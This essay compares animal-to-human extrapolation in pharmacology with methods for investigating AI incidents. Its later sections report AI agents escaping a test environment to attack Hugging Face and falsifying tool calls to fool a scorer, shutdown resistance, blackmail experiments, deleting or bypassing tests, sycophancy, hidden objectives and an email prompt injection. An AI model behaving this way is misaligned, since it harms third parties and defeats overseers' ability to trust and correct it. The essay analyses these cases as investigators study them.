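Steel named the obvious difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that the human mechanism matches the animal one, researchers have to study humans. If they learn enough to be sure of the match, they may already know whether the substance harms humans, and so no longer need the animal studies.

Steel answers that researchers need to compare only the stages likely to differ. Howick and colleagues reply that this still requires human studies at each of those stages, which makes the rat study redundant. They add that the evidence favouring rats over mice came from laboratory tests on human blood samples, which did not measure any clinical outcome.

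The second point undermines the first. Blood samples can show how human enzymes metabolize aflatoxin, but not whether people who eat it get cancer, so researchers still need evidence from the rats. Williamson argues more generally that evidence about humans can show that the mechanisms are similar even when it is too weak to establish the effect.

The circle is a more serious problem when researchers want to predict the size of an effect. They can often infer from rats that a substance is dangerous to people. But to predict how many people it will harm, they need to know how much of it people absorb and how quickly their bodies clear it. Learning this requires studying humans in some detail.

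### Objections to relying on mechanisms

Howick and colleagues raise three other objections. One is Solomon's worry about incomplete knowledge. It applies to bottlenecks too, because researchers who think they have found a bottleneck may have missed a route around it.

Mechanisms studied in a laboratory may also behave differently outside it. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of liver enzymes that help break down about half of known drugs, as well as many steroids. Yet in a clinical study it did not lower people's levels of androgens, a group of steroid hormones.

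They also point out that mechanisms can act paradoxically. Epilepsy drugs, for example, sometimes cause seizures, so two populations could share a mechanism and still respond differently.

Parkkinen and Williamson (2017), in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, reply that these are mainly reasons not to predict an effect from a mechanism alone. In extrapolation, researchers already have a comparison that shows the effect in one population, and they use the mechanism only to judge whether the effect will carry over. This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because an undiscovered mechanism in the second population can still cancel the effect or add a new one.

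They also describe ways to judge similarity without knowing every stage:

| Method | Reasoning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple induction | Many species respond this way, so humans probably do | Humans may be an exception |
| Evolutionary reasoning | Related species inherited the mechanism from an ancestor that humans share | Humans may have other mechanisms that change the result |
| Robustness analysis | Very different species give the same result, so it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one | The experiments may share an error |

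Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, use robustness to defend IARC's verdict that benzo[a]pyrene is carcinogenic to humans. The chemical caused tumours in eight species. A quirk of mouse biology could explain tumours in mice, but not in monkeys, newts and ducks as well. Researchers had also found the same kind of DNA damage in chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers as in mice. Together, these findings make a strong case for the verdict. The agreement between species would be weaker evidence if all the animals had received doses far above anything people encounter, since the results would then share a source of error.

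Williamson cites other IARC decisions in which comparing mechanisms changed the verdict. D-limonene, a chemical in citrus peel, causes tumours in male rats through a protein that only male rats have, so the agency did not infer that it causes cancer in humans. In 2000, IARC lowered its rating of DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, because the mechanism behind the tumours in rats and mice seemed irrelevant to humans. It raised the rating again in 2011 after researchers found other pathways, some of which operate in humans. Williamson takes the reversal as evidence that IARC follows the mechanisms, but it illustrates Howick's worry about incomplete knowledge at least as well, since people could have relied on the lower rating for eleven years.

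Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms can help when they are well understood. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail elderly people have weaker livers, so doctors could have foreseen the danger to them. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan can tell the two apart. In the benoxaprofen case, the mechanism gives a reason not to extrapolate. This requires less knowledge than a reason to extrapolate, because one relevant difference is enough to raise doubt, while confidence requires that there be no important difference.

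### One success and one failure

Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver uses to make it. The Japanese biochemist Akira Endo and his colleagues isolated the first one, compactin, in 1972, but it had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and their company nearly abandoned it. Parkkinen and Williamson describe how Endo then found that rats respond to the drug by making more of the enzyme, which cancels the effect. He inferred that compactin should work in species that don't compensate this way, and it did in dogs and monkeys.

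Endo's explanation was more than an excuse for a failed experiment, because it predicted a new result that researchers could check. Later statins also worked in people. In a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 patients with heart disease, published in 1994, 8% of those on simvastatin died within about five years, compared with 12% on placebo. The animal studies gave researchers a reason to run human trials, which established the benefit.

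The antibody TGN1412 shows how the same kind of reasoning can fail. It activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to the receptor CD28. Its developers tested it on monkeys because the outer part of the receptor, where the antibody binds, is identical in monkeys and humans. The monkeys tolerated it well. In 2006 researchers gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys, and all six had a cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction that damages organs.

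Later research suggested an explanation. The human T cells that drove the reaction carry CD28, but the equivalent cells in monkeys do not. The developers had compared the receptor itself and found a perfect match, without knowing that the two species carry it on different cells. Steel could say that they compared too few stages, but after the disaster it is much easier to tell which stages mattered. The mistake was also more dangerous than a wrong prediction about a drug's benefits, because researchers can test a hoped-for benefit in people before relying on it, but they have to extrapolate safety before anyone takes the first dose.

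Regulators have been relying less on animal tests. In 2022 the US Congress removed the explicit requirement for animal tests before human trials, so companies can submit evidence from human cells, miniature organs on chips or computer models instead. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, beginning with antibodies, and said it wanted animal studies to become the exception within three to five years. European Union law already requires scientists to use a recognised alternative to an animal test where one is available.

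Testing a drug on human cells avoids the difference between species, but cells in a dish lack the rest of the body. Laboratory tests on human blood cells failed to reproduce the reaction to TGN1412 when researchers mixed the antibody with the cells, but succeeded when they fixed it to a surface. Regulators who replace monkey tests with human cell tests will therefore still need to ask which parts of the mechanism the new tests leave out.

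### Whether the original claim then needs a mechanism

If researchers need a mechanism to carry a finding to new people, perhaps they also needed it to establish the finding. Williamson comes close to saying so. He points out that the people in a trial are almost never the people who will receive the treatment, so nearly every causal claim that matters to medicine is an extrapolation. On his account, researchers must establish both a correlation and a mechanism in the new population to establish a causal claim about it. The original finding helps support the correlation, provided the mechanisms in the two populations are similar enough.

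He contrasts this with an approach he thinks orthodox evidence-based medicine suggests, in which a good trial establishes the effect in one population and weaker studies in another need only be consistent with it. He objects that this holds the trial to a strict standard and the evidence from the second population to a lax one. Howick and colleagues don't reason this way, though the objection would be fair to anyone who did. They recommend more scepticism about extrapolation in general, and suggest introducing a treatment gradually while checking its results.

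Broadbent could reply that a claim about the people studied and a claim about a new population are separate, and can need different evidence. We can establish that a drug prevented deaths among the patients in a trial even if nobody can say whether it will do the same for older patients. The nutrition programme's failure in Bangladesh did not show that it had failed in Tamil Nadu.

The second answer is more convincing logically, but the first has more force in practice because people rarely state causal claims so narrowly. Someone who says that a drug "works" usually means that it will work for future patients, and the trial alone doesn't establish that.

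Even the broader claim may not require separate evidence of a mechanism. IARC classed processed meat as a cause of cancer based on human studies alone, because its association with bowel cancer was consistent across populations. Wilde and Parkkinen reconcile this with the Russo-Williamson thesis in the same way that Williamson does in his concession about very good comparisons.

Philosophers also disagree about how much we can infer about new populations from a mechanism. Russo and Williamson originally argued that a plausible mechanism is evidence that an effect is stable, because the same mechanism is likely to occur in many people. Dragulinescu (2012) draws on Cartwright's work to dispute this in *On ‘Stabilising’ medical mechanisms, truth-makers and epistemic causality*. Endo's research gives Russo and Williamson's claim some support, because he learned more about where compactin would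 work by studying its mechanism than he could have by repeating the rat experiment.

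## What behavioural evidence can establish about an AI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and use other software. OpenAI had not told these agents to attack anyone. To find out why the agents broke in, investigators had to explain a single event, as a doctor does with a suspected drug reaction. But unlike doctors, people who investigate AI systems can sometimes run the same system again from the same starting point.

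### Three causal questions

People who ask why an AI system misbehaved may want to know what in the situation triggered the behaviour, what in training produced the tendency, or what inside the model generated the behaviour. Suppose an agent is asked to write a program that passes a set of tests, but deletes the tests instead. The trigger might be a test that no correct program could pass. The tendency might come from training that rewarded the model whenever no test failed. Some computation inside the model must also have led from the failing test to the command that deleted the tests.

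Each question needs a different comparison:

| Question | What investigators keep the same | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the behaviour? | The model | The instructions, task or tools |
| What in training produced the tendency? | The situation | The model, by using a checkpoint (a copy saved earlier in training) or retraining without the suspected ingredient |
| What inside the model generated it? | The model and the situation | The model's internal states as it runs |

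Both answers can be correct, since repairing the impossible test or changing the rewards might each have prevented the deletion. But a company that answers only the question about the trigger may fix one test and leave in place a tendency that another test could trigger.

### Rerunning a model

Investigators can load a copy of a language model, give it everything the original had seen up to the moment before it acted, and change one sentence. They can do this a thousand times without any run affecting the others, because the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay the same from one run to the next. By contrast, when a doctor restarts a suspected drug, the first exposure may already have changed the patient's body.

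The same model can still act differently on the same input, because text generation usually involves some randomness, so investigators have to compare rates. Suppose the agent deletes the tests in 20% of reruns, but in only 5% after someone repairs the impossible test. If the reruns match the original conditions, there is at least a 75% chance that the original deletion would not have happened without the impossible test. Studying rare behaviour this way takes many runs. If an agent does something once in 1,000 runs, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

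A changed environment can also spoil a rerun. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), which argues for a discipline of "model forensics", says that investigators need at least the full message history and a copy of the agent's files. These may not be enough if the agent used live websites. The post suggests having another language model simulate the websites' replies, but a simulation may leave out the detail that mattered.

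A model may also recognise that it is in a test, a problem similar to unblinding in a drug trial. It might then behave better or worse than it would in real use. The post cites research on Gemini models that took a particular bad action because they recognised that they were being tested for it. Outsiders also can't rerun a model if the company has withdrawn the weights or won't share them.

### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

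When a model is easy to rerun, investigators can test many explanations of its behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, collecting 30 responses to each. A second AI model read the responses, picked out unexpected behaviour and tried to explain it. It then ran 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour recurred. A separate AI judge scored how well the results supported the explanation.

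In one case, Google's model Gemma had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrongly claimed in 26 of 30 responses that it returned 2 to 9. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the original names had evidently misled Gemma.

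Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved the rate by 15 or less. With 30 responses with the edit and 30 without, chance would hardly ever produce a 50-point change. But many serious incidents involve behaviour so rare that 30 responses would usually miss it.

An edit can also change several things at once, and some outputs change for no apparent reason, as when a small rewording changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases for their main results. They still rely only on the measured effects of the edits and don't treat the written explanations as true, because many are probably partly wrong. They also limit the explanations to behaviour. The experiment that renamed the inputs shows what triggered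 Gemma's mistake, but not how the model computed its answer or what in training made it rely on names.

### Shutdown resistance and the problem of motive

Investigators often want to know about a motive as well as a trigger. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a series of maths problems. This looked like a drive to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar test at Google DeepMind. After a few problems, a message warned the model that asking for the next one would shut it down. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

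| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Instructions say allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

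In the first row, Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, including reading a file or trying to submit answers early, so 93% is not the rate at which the model sabotaged the shutdown. The change from 84% to 100% followed two edits made together: the new instructions gave shutdown priority, and they told the model to keep asking for problems because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing.

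The new, clarified instructions also produced full compliance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and they also worked less well than the new ones in Google DeepMind's test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did, though they did not rule out such a drive.

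A critic replied in the comments that the model may have resisted because being shut down would stop it finishing its task, and given way only because explicit instructions mattered more. This objection is serious because a model that avoids shutdown only to finish a task should comply once the task is done, and the explanation from unclear instructions predicts the same behaviour. The edits therefore show what triggered the resistance, but not which explanation is right. They do count against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, because a model with that drive should have resisted being wiped.

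Investigators can sometimes separate possible motives by finding a test on which each would produce a different result. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that had to add an automatic check to some code and save its work. The check found many existing errors, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed it, against its instructions, instead of fixing them. The model did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never said that someone else in its position should leave the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. It also didn't choose a narrow review of its work more often after cheating, as it should have if it was hiding the workaround. The post concludes that the model was lazy and finds no substantial evidence of anything worse, but warns that the last test could have failed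 for other reasons.

The post also lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have innocent explanations. These are a good reason not to infer a motive from an action alone, but we can't tell from them how often alarming behaviour has an innocent explanation, because they were chosen to show that it can.

### Comparing versions of a model

Investigators have to compare models to learn what in training caused a behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began restoring an earlier version three days later.

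Going back to an earlier version is like stopping a drug, except that investigators can give both versions the same prompts on the same day. If only the updated model flatters people, the update is responsible, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". This is plausible because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. But The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes had combined, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the effect stronger. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them while keeping the other changes. Memory is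 part of the model's situation rather than its training, so researchers could test its effect by switching it off.

### OpenAI's evidence about the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

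OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026. Four of its findings bear on why the agents acted as they did:

| Finding | Question | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved | Trigger | Observational comparison between tasks |
| Agents with a higher reasoning setting used the board more | Trigger | Comparison between settings that OpenAI chose |
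| Probing of the surrounding systems increased during a training run | Training | Trend over time, with no control group |
| The setup OpenAI uses for customers cut the tendency more than 100-fold | Trigger | Edited reruns, with preliminary results |

There were 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. If agents had discussed 100 different tasks on the board, about 93 would have come from those 198 and 7 from the other 700. That is 47% of the unsolved tasks and 1% of the rest, so an unsolved task would have been about 47 times as likely to appear.

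To explain a ratio that large, a confounder would have to be distributed extremely unevenly between agents with impossible tasks and agents with solvable ones. Longer running time is part of the explanation, but it isn't a confounder if the impossible tasks caused it. An agent with a solvable task may finish before it finds the board, while one with an impossible task keeps looking for another way to succeed. The records fit this account. Before it posted a request for help, the agent that started the main board had spent seven hours on its task and concluded that nobody could solve it as intended.

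Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if nobody could exploit the software through the specified flaw, which is not quite the same as the task never having been solved. They cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, yet only 22% were never solved. Either the estimate is too high or models have sometimes reached correct answers by another route. A more direct test would give the impossible tasks to one set of agents and repaired versions to a matched set of agents.

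The result for reasoning effort is similar to Hill's gradient. Because OpenAI chose the effort setting, finding the board could not have raised it. The result would be harder to interpret if OpenAI had compared agents by how much they actually reasoned, because an agent that found the board had more to read and think about.

The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI describes exercises where the model earned a reward by going outside its limits. In one, an agent had to set a post to a particular time but had no control for doing this, so it obtained administrator access and changed the time. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over part of a training run. Serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased sharply, although the overall rate stayed about the same.

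Rewards for such behaviour are a good explanation, but models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model may find more ways around its limits without being more inclined to. The research model was also trained while agents were already leaving each other notes on the shared server, so it may have learned to look for such notes. Running earlier checkpoints on the same tasks would show when the tendency appeared. OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the rewards to show that they caused the tendency. Retraining a smaller model would be cheaper, but researchers would then have to extrapolate to the larger one, much as they do from rats to people.

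The 100-fold reduction comes closest to an experiment on the trigger. OpenAI replaced the simple instructions it gives research models with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers. Because it changed both at once, the result doesn't show which change mattered. OpenAI also told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not query the main research model, so these tests may have used a different one. Even a reduction this large may not be enough when so many agents are running, since a single agent started the message board. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems under the simple instructions, a 100-fold reduction would still leave ten that would.

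The agents also influenced each other, whereas the usual analysis of a trial assumes that subjects do not. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, up from about 20% before one agent confirmed a way in. Rerunning one agent with an empty board would therefore remove what may have been the main trigger for most of the attackers. The 700 attackers are also more like one outbreak of an infectious disease than 700 independent cases. To learn how often such outbreaks happen, investigators would have to rerun the whole group many times in a sealed environment.

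### What outside investigators could not check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main research model, so they could read what its agents had done but not rerun them with anything changed. They had also agreed with OpenAI that two questions were out of scope, namely what in training had caused the agents' behaviour and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

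About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or its result differed from what had happened. The agents had developed this technique to deceive an automatic scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. A drug trial would have a similar problem if some patients could edit their own charts.

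The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. These agents made mistakes that took time to find, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had been deceptive. OpenAI had also selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. This was sensible for reconstructing the attack, but it left no comparison group of agents that had never found the board.

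METR had asked for much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Rerunning the models would help identify what triggers the behaviour, and studying the training data would help explain where the tendency came from.

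### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is behaviour in the sense that investigators can read it without examining the model's internals. But the model also uses the text as it continues, so the reasoning may be a causal step between the trigger and the action. If so, the text can provide mechanistic evidence.

As with the extra heartbeats in CAST, investigators should not assume that a model's stated reasoning is a step in causing its action. They can test this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites experiments by Macar and colleagues on models that blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed people. A model's stated motive can therefore have little effect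 on what it does.

This matters for the Hugging Face attack because the two reports describe the agents' aims differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk's team had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, though Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

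These numbers show how often the agents' reasoning mentioned each aim, not how many agents would have stayed out of the attack without it. A rerun could test this. The agents already knew how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. If investigators told the agents this in a rerun and the agents no longer attacked Hugging Face, their false belief about the scorer was probably a cause of the attack.

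Written reasoning is more helpful for telling a mistake from a knowing violation. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That is hard to read as confusion about what OpenAI wanted. In the shutdown test, by contrast, Gemini often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of the runs without advance warning in which it failed to comply, and in 89% of such runs when the instructions had told it to allow a shutdown.

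The agents' reasoning was also more candid than the record of their actions, because they falsified tool calls but wrote openly about doing so. Wijk and colleagues saw little interest among the agents in disguising their reasoning. Investigators can't count on this, since Karvonen and colleagues found cases where models' written reasoning misrepresented why they gave an answer. Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well. They therefore found no sign that the first model had special knowledge of itself.

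A model's reasoning can suggest what to test even when it is unreliable. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini's reasoning and noticed that it mentioned finishing the maths or saving progress whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the warning. They then rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown took priority.

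## Whether attributing an AI incident should require interpretability

A model's written reasoning can leave out what led it to act, so an investigator may want to look inside the model. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs through its activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into a reply. Anyone with a copy of a model can record every activation and change any of them, whereas a pharmacologist has to infer what lithium does in the brain from blood samples and scans.

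Investigators with this access can choose what to change when they rerun a model, so they have less need of a mechanism to rule out confounders. Williamson's version of the Russo-Williamson thesis requires only good reason to believe that some mechanism exists, and nobody doubts that an AI model has one. People who want to require interpretability are therefore asking for more than the thesis does. They want an interpretation of the model's calculations, and they need to explain why reruns can't replace it.

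### What each method can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Associational questions are about whether two things go together, interventional questions are about whether changing one changes the other, and counterfactual questions are about whether changing one would have made a difference in a particular case. In medicine, these correspond roughly to a cohort study, a randomised trial and the question of whether a drug caused a particular patient's rash. Evidence that answers a question at one level doesn't answer the question at the level above.

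| Method | What the investigator does | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict a concept from activations | The activations carry information about the concept | Whether the model uses that information |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network to break activations down into "features", then labels them | The label predicts when the feature is active | Whether the feature affects the output |
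| Activation patching | Replaces activations in one run with those from another | Changing this part can change the output | Whether the behaviour depends on this part alone |
| Steering | Adds a pattern to the activations or subtracts it | The pattern can push behaviour in some direction | Whether the model normally uses the pattern |
| Circuit or attribution graph | Proposes a pathway from input to output, then removes parts of it | Removing them changes behaviour on the tested prompts | Whether another pathway fits equally well |

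Probes and sparse autoencoders provide associational evidence, while patching and steering are interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers also look for circuits because features describe activations in isolation, but many behaviours come from components interacting across a model's layers.

Suppose investigators apply a deception probe to an agent that deleted the tests it had to pass, and the probe flags 90% of deceptive actions and 5% of honest ones. If only one such deletion in 100 is deceptive, a flagged deletion has about a 15% chance of being deceptive. If investigators already put the chance of deception at 50% after reading the agent's written reasoning, a flag raises it to about 95%. These rates may also not hold in a real incident. Researchers often develop these probes on models they have told to lie, and Joshi and colleagues cite evidence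 that probes can fail when the data change.

Interventions are more informative. Suppose the agent deletes the tests in 20% of reruns, but in only 4% when investigators suppress a pattern they have labelled "impossible task". That would be good evidence that the pattern contributes to the deletions. But suppressing any large pattern might leave the agent too confused to delete anything, so the investigators should also suppress a random pattern of the same size and check that the agent can still write working programs.

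Even a clean result would not show that investigators had found *the* mechanism. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can make it refuse by changing its activations, they know that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They don't know whether the model has other routes to refusal, or whether the same change would work against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its safeguards. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported.

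Investigators attributing an incident want to know whether this particular deletion would have happened without the pattern. Joshi and colleagues think such counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable at present, partly because investigators have to specify what else stays the same. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, is more favourable about the lowest level of description, calling mechanistic interpretability an example of exact causal discovery on a model's computational graph. If a company has kept the exact input and the random choices, investigators can in principle replay the original run with one activation changed.

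The two views are compatible. A replay can show what one activation did, but not that the activation stands for "knows this is forbidden". Karimi also acknowledges that people cannot understand billions of low-level parts without grouping them into more meaningful units.

### Who would require it

Someone could require interpretability for every attribution, require it only for certain claims, or accept behavioural evidence by itself. Much of the relevant argument is about whether to approve or trust an AI system, so it needs to be adjusted somewhat before it applies to incidents.

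*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". A supporter of requiring interpretability for AI incidents in general could add that a company can't be sure it has fixed a problem if it can't explain what happened inside its model.

Requiring interpretability seems too strict for simple cases. Comparing two versions of ChatGPT was enough to attribute its sycophancy to an update. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. But retraining the model without the suspected changes would have been a much better way to find it than examining the finished model.

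The most plausible limited requirement covers claims that a model knowingly deceived someone and claims that a fix will work in new situations. Joshi and colleagues support something like the second part of this requirement, arguing that people who deploy AI where safety is critical cannot avoid asking why a method works and when it will stop working.

Identifying deception may require interpretability, because a mistaken model and a lying one can produce the same false report. Sometimes behaviour is enough to tell them apart, though. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some falsified their records. Internal evidence matters more when a model's reasoning looks innocent. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can teach them to hide it. If developers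 train their models this way, written reasoning, one of the best sources for behavioural investigators, will become a worse guide to deception.

Using internal evidence to show that a fix will generalise leads to the extrapolator's circle, because investigators who check the model's pathway in a new situation could instead observe what the model does there. They can escape the circle when the new situation is dangerous or expensive to create, if they can compare activations without letting the model act.

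People who think testing is enough can cite an article by Babic and colleagues, which *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) discusses. They call the apparent advantage of explainable AI in health care "fool's gold", because explanations produced after the fact are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for a prediction. This objection is strong against explaining a model with a simpler one that imitates it, but weaker against patching and steering, which change the original model and measure the result.

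Ezell and colleagues want investigators to receive activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. These would make behavioural investigation practical. In one of their examples, an email containing hidden instructions made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private information. With the logs and a working copy of the agent, investigators could remove those instructions and see whether the leak stopped. If it did, they could attribute the leak to the email without an interpretability study, although such a study might explain why the model obeyed the instructions.

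### Whether opaque AI is like lithium

People who defend opaque AI by comparing it with drugs like aspirin and lithium argue that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that doctors have harmed patients by trusting explanations too much. For example, surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Insisting on an AI system that people can understand will harm patients if an opaque one diagnoses disease more accurately.

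The argument is persuasive when the tests match the intended use. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the network to decide who could go home, it would have endangered those patients. Checking the predictions against more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger. Someone had to notice how the network treated asthma or test the new policy on patients.

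Evidence about a drug also stays relevant for longer than evidence about an AI model. Lithium is the same substance that John Cade gave his patients in the 1940s, and human bodies have hardly changed, so doctors could build up evidence for decades. AI companies often replace their models within months. A year of good behaviour by one model is only indirect evidence about its successor, just as a drug's results in one species are only indirect evidence about its effects in another.

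This difference supports interpretability less than it may seem to, because mechanistic evidence also goes out of date when a circuit in one model doesn't exist in the next, as may happen. Behavioural tests are also quick to repeat. Karvonen and colleagues could run models on tens of thousands of prompts, whereas psychiatrists took about twenty years to get from Cade's first patients to a double-blind trial of whether lithium prevents relapses. But AI lacks lithium's long record of use, and doctors find many rare or slow harms through such records.

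A more important difference is that an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, whereas a drug can't. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests after they suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test. An investigator who fears that a model will recognise a rerun as a test could try the same technique. This would combine the two kinds of evidence, since the investigator would change the model's internals to make a behavioural comparison more trustworthy.

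### What auditing exercises have found

Researchers can measure how much internal access helps by training a model to have a hidden tendency and asking investigators to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the successful teams also had its weights and training data.

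This result can't show that interpretability made the difference, because the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and only one team lacked them. If the successful teams found the objective by searching the training data, they didn't need the internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which behavioural access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

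Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
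|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many forced openings to the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the tool in the last row uses the model's internals. Other internal tools did better, but none matched the best behavioural ones. How much the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. They made little difference for models that had the same weaker training but had learned from example conversations. For models with stronger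 training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

Internal tools did help in some cases. One model criticised laws regulating AI, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 attempts with conversation alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI regulation and criticism of governments, and in 14 with an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

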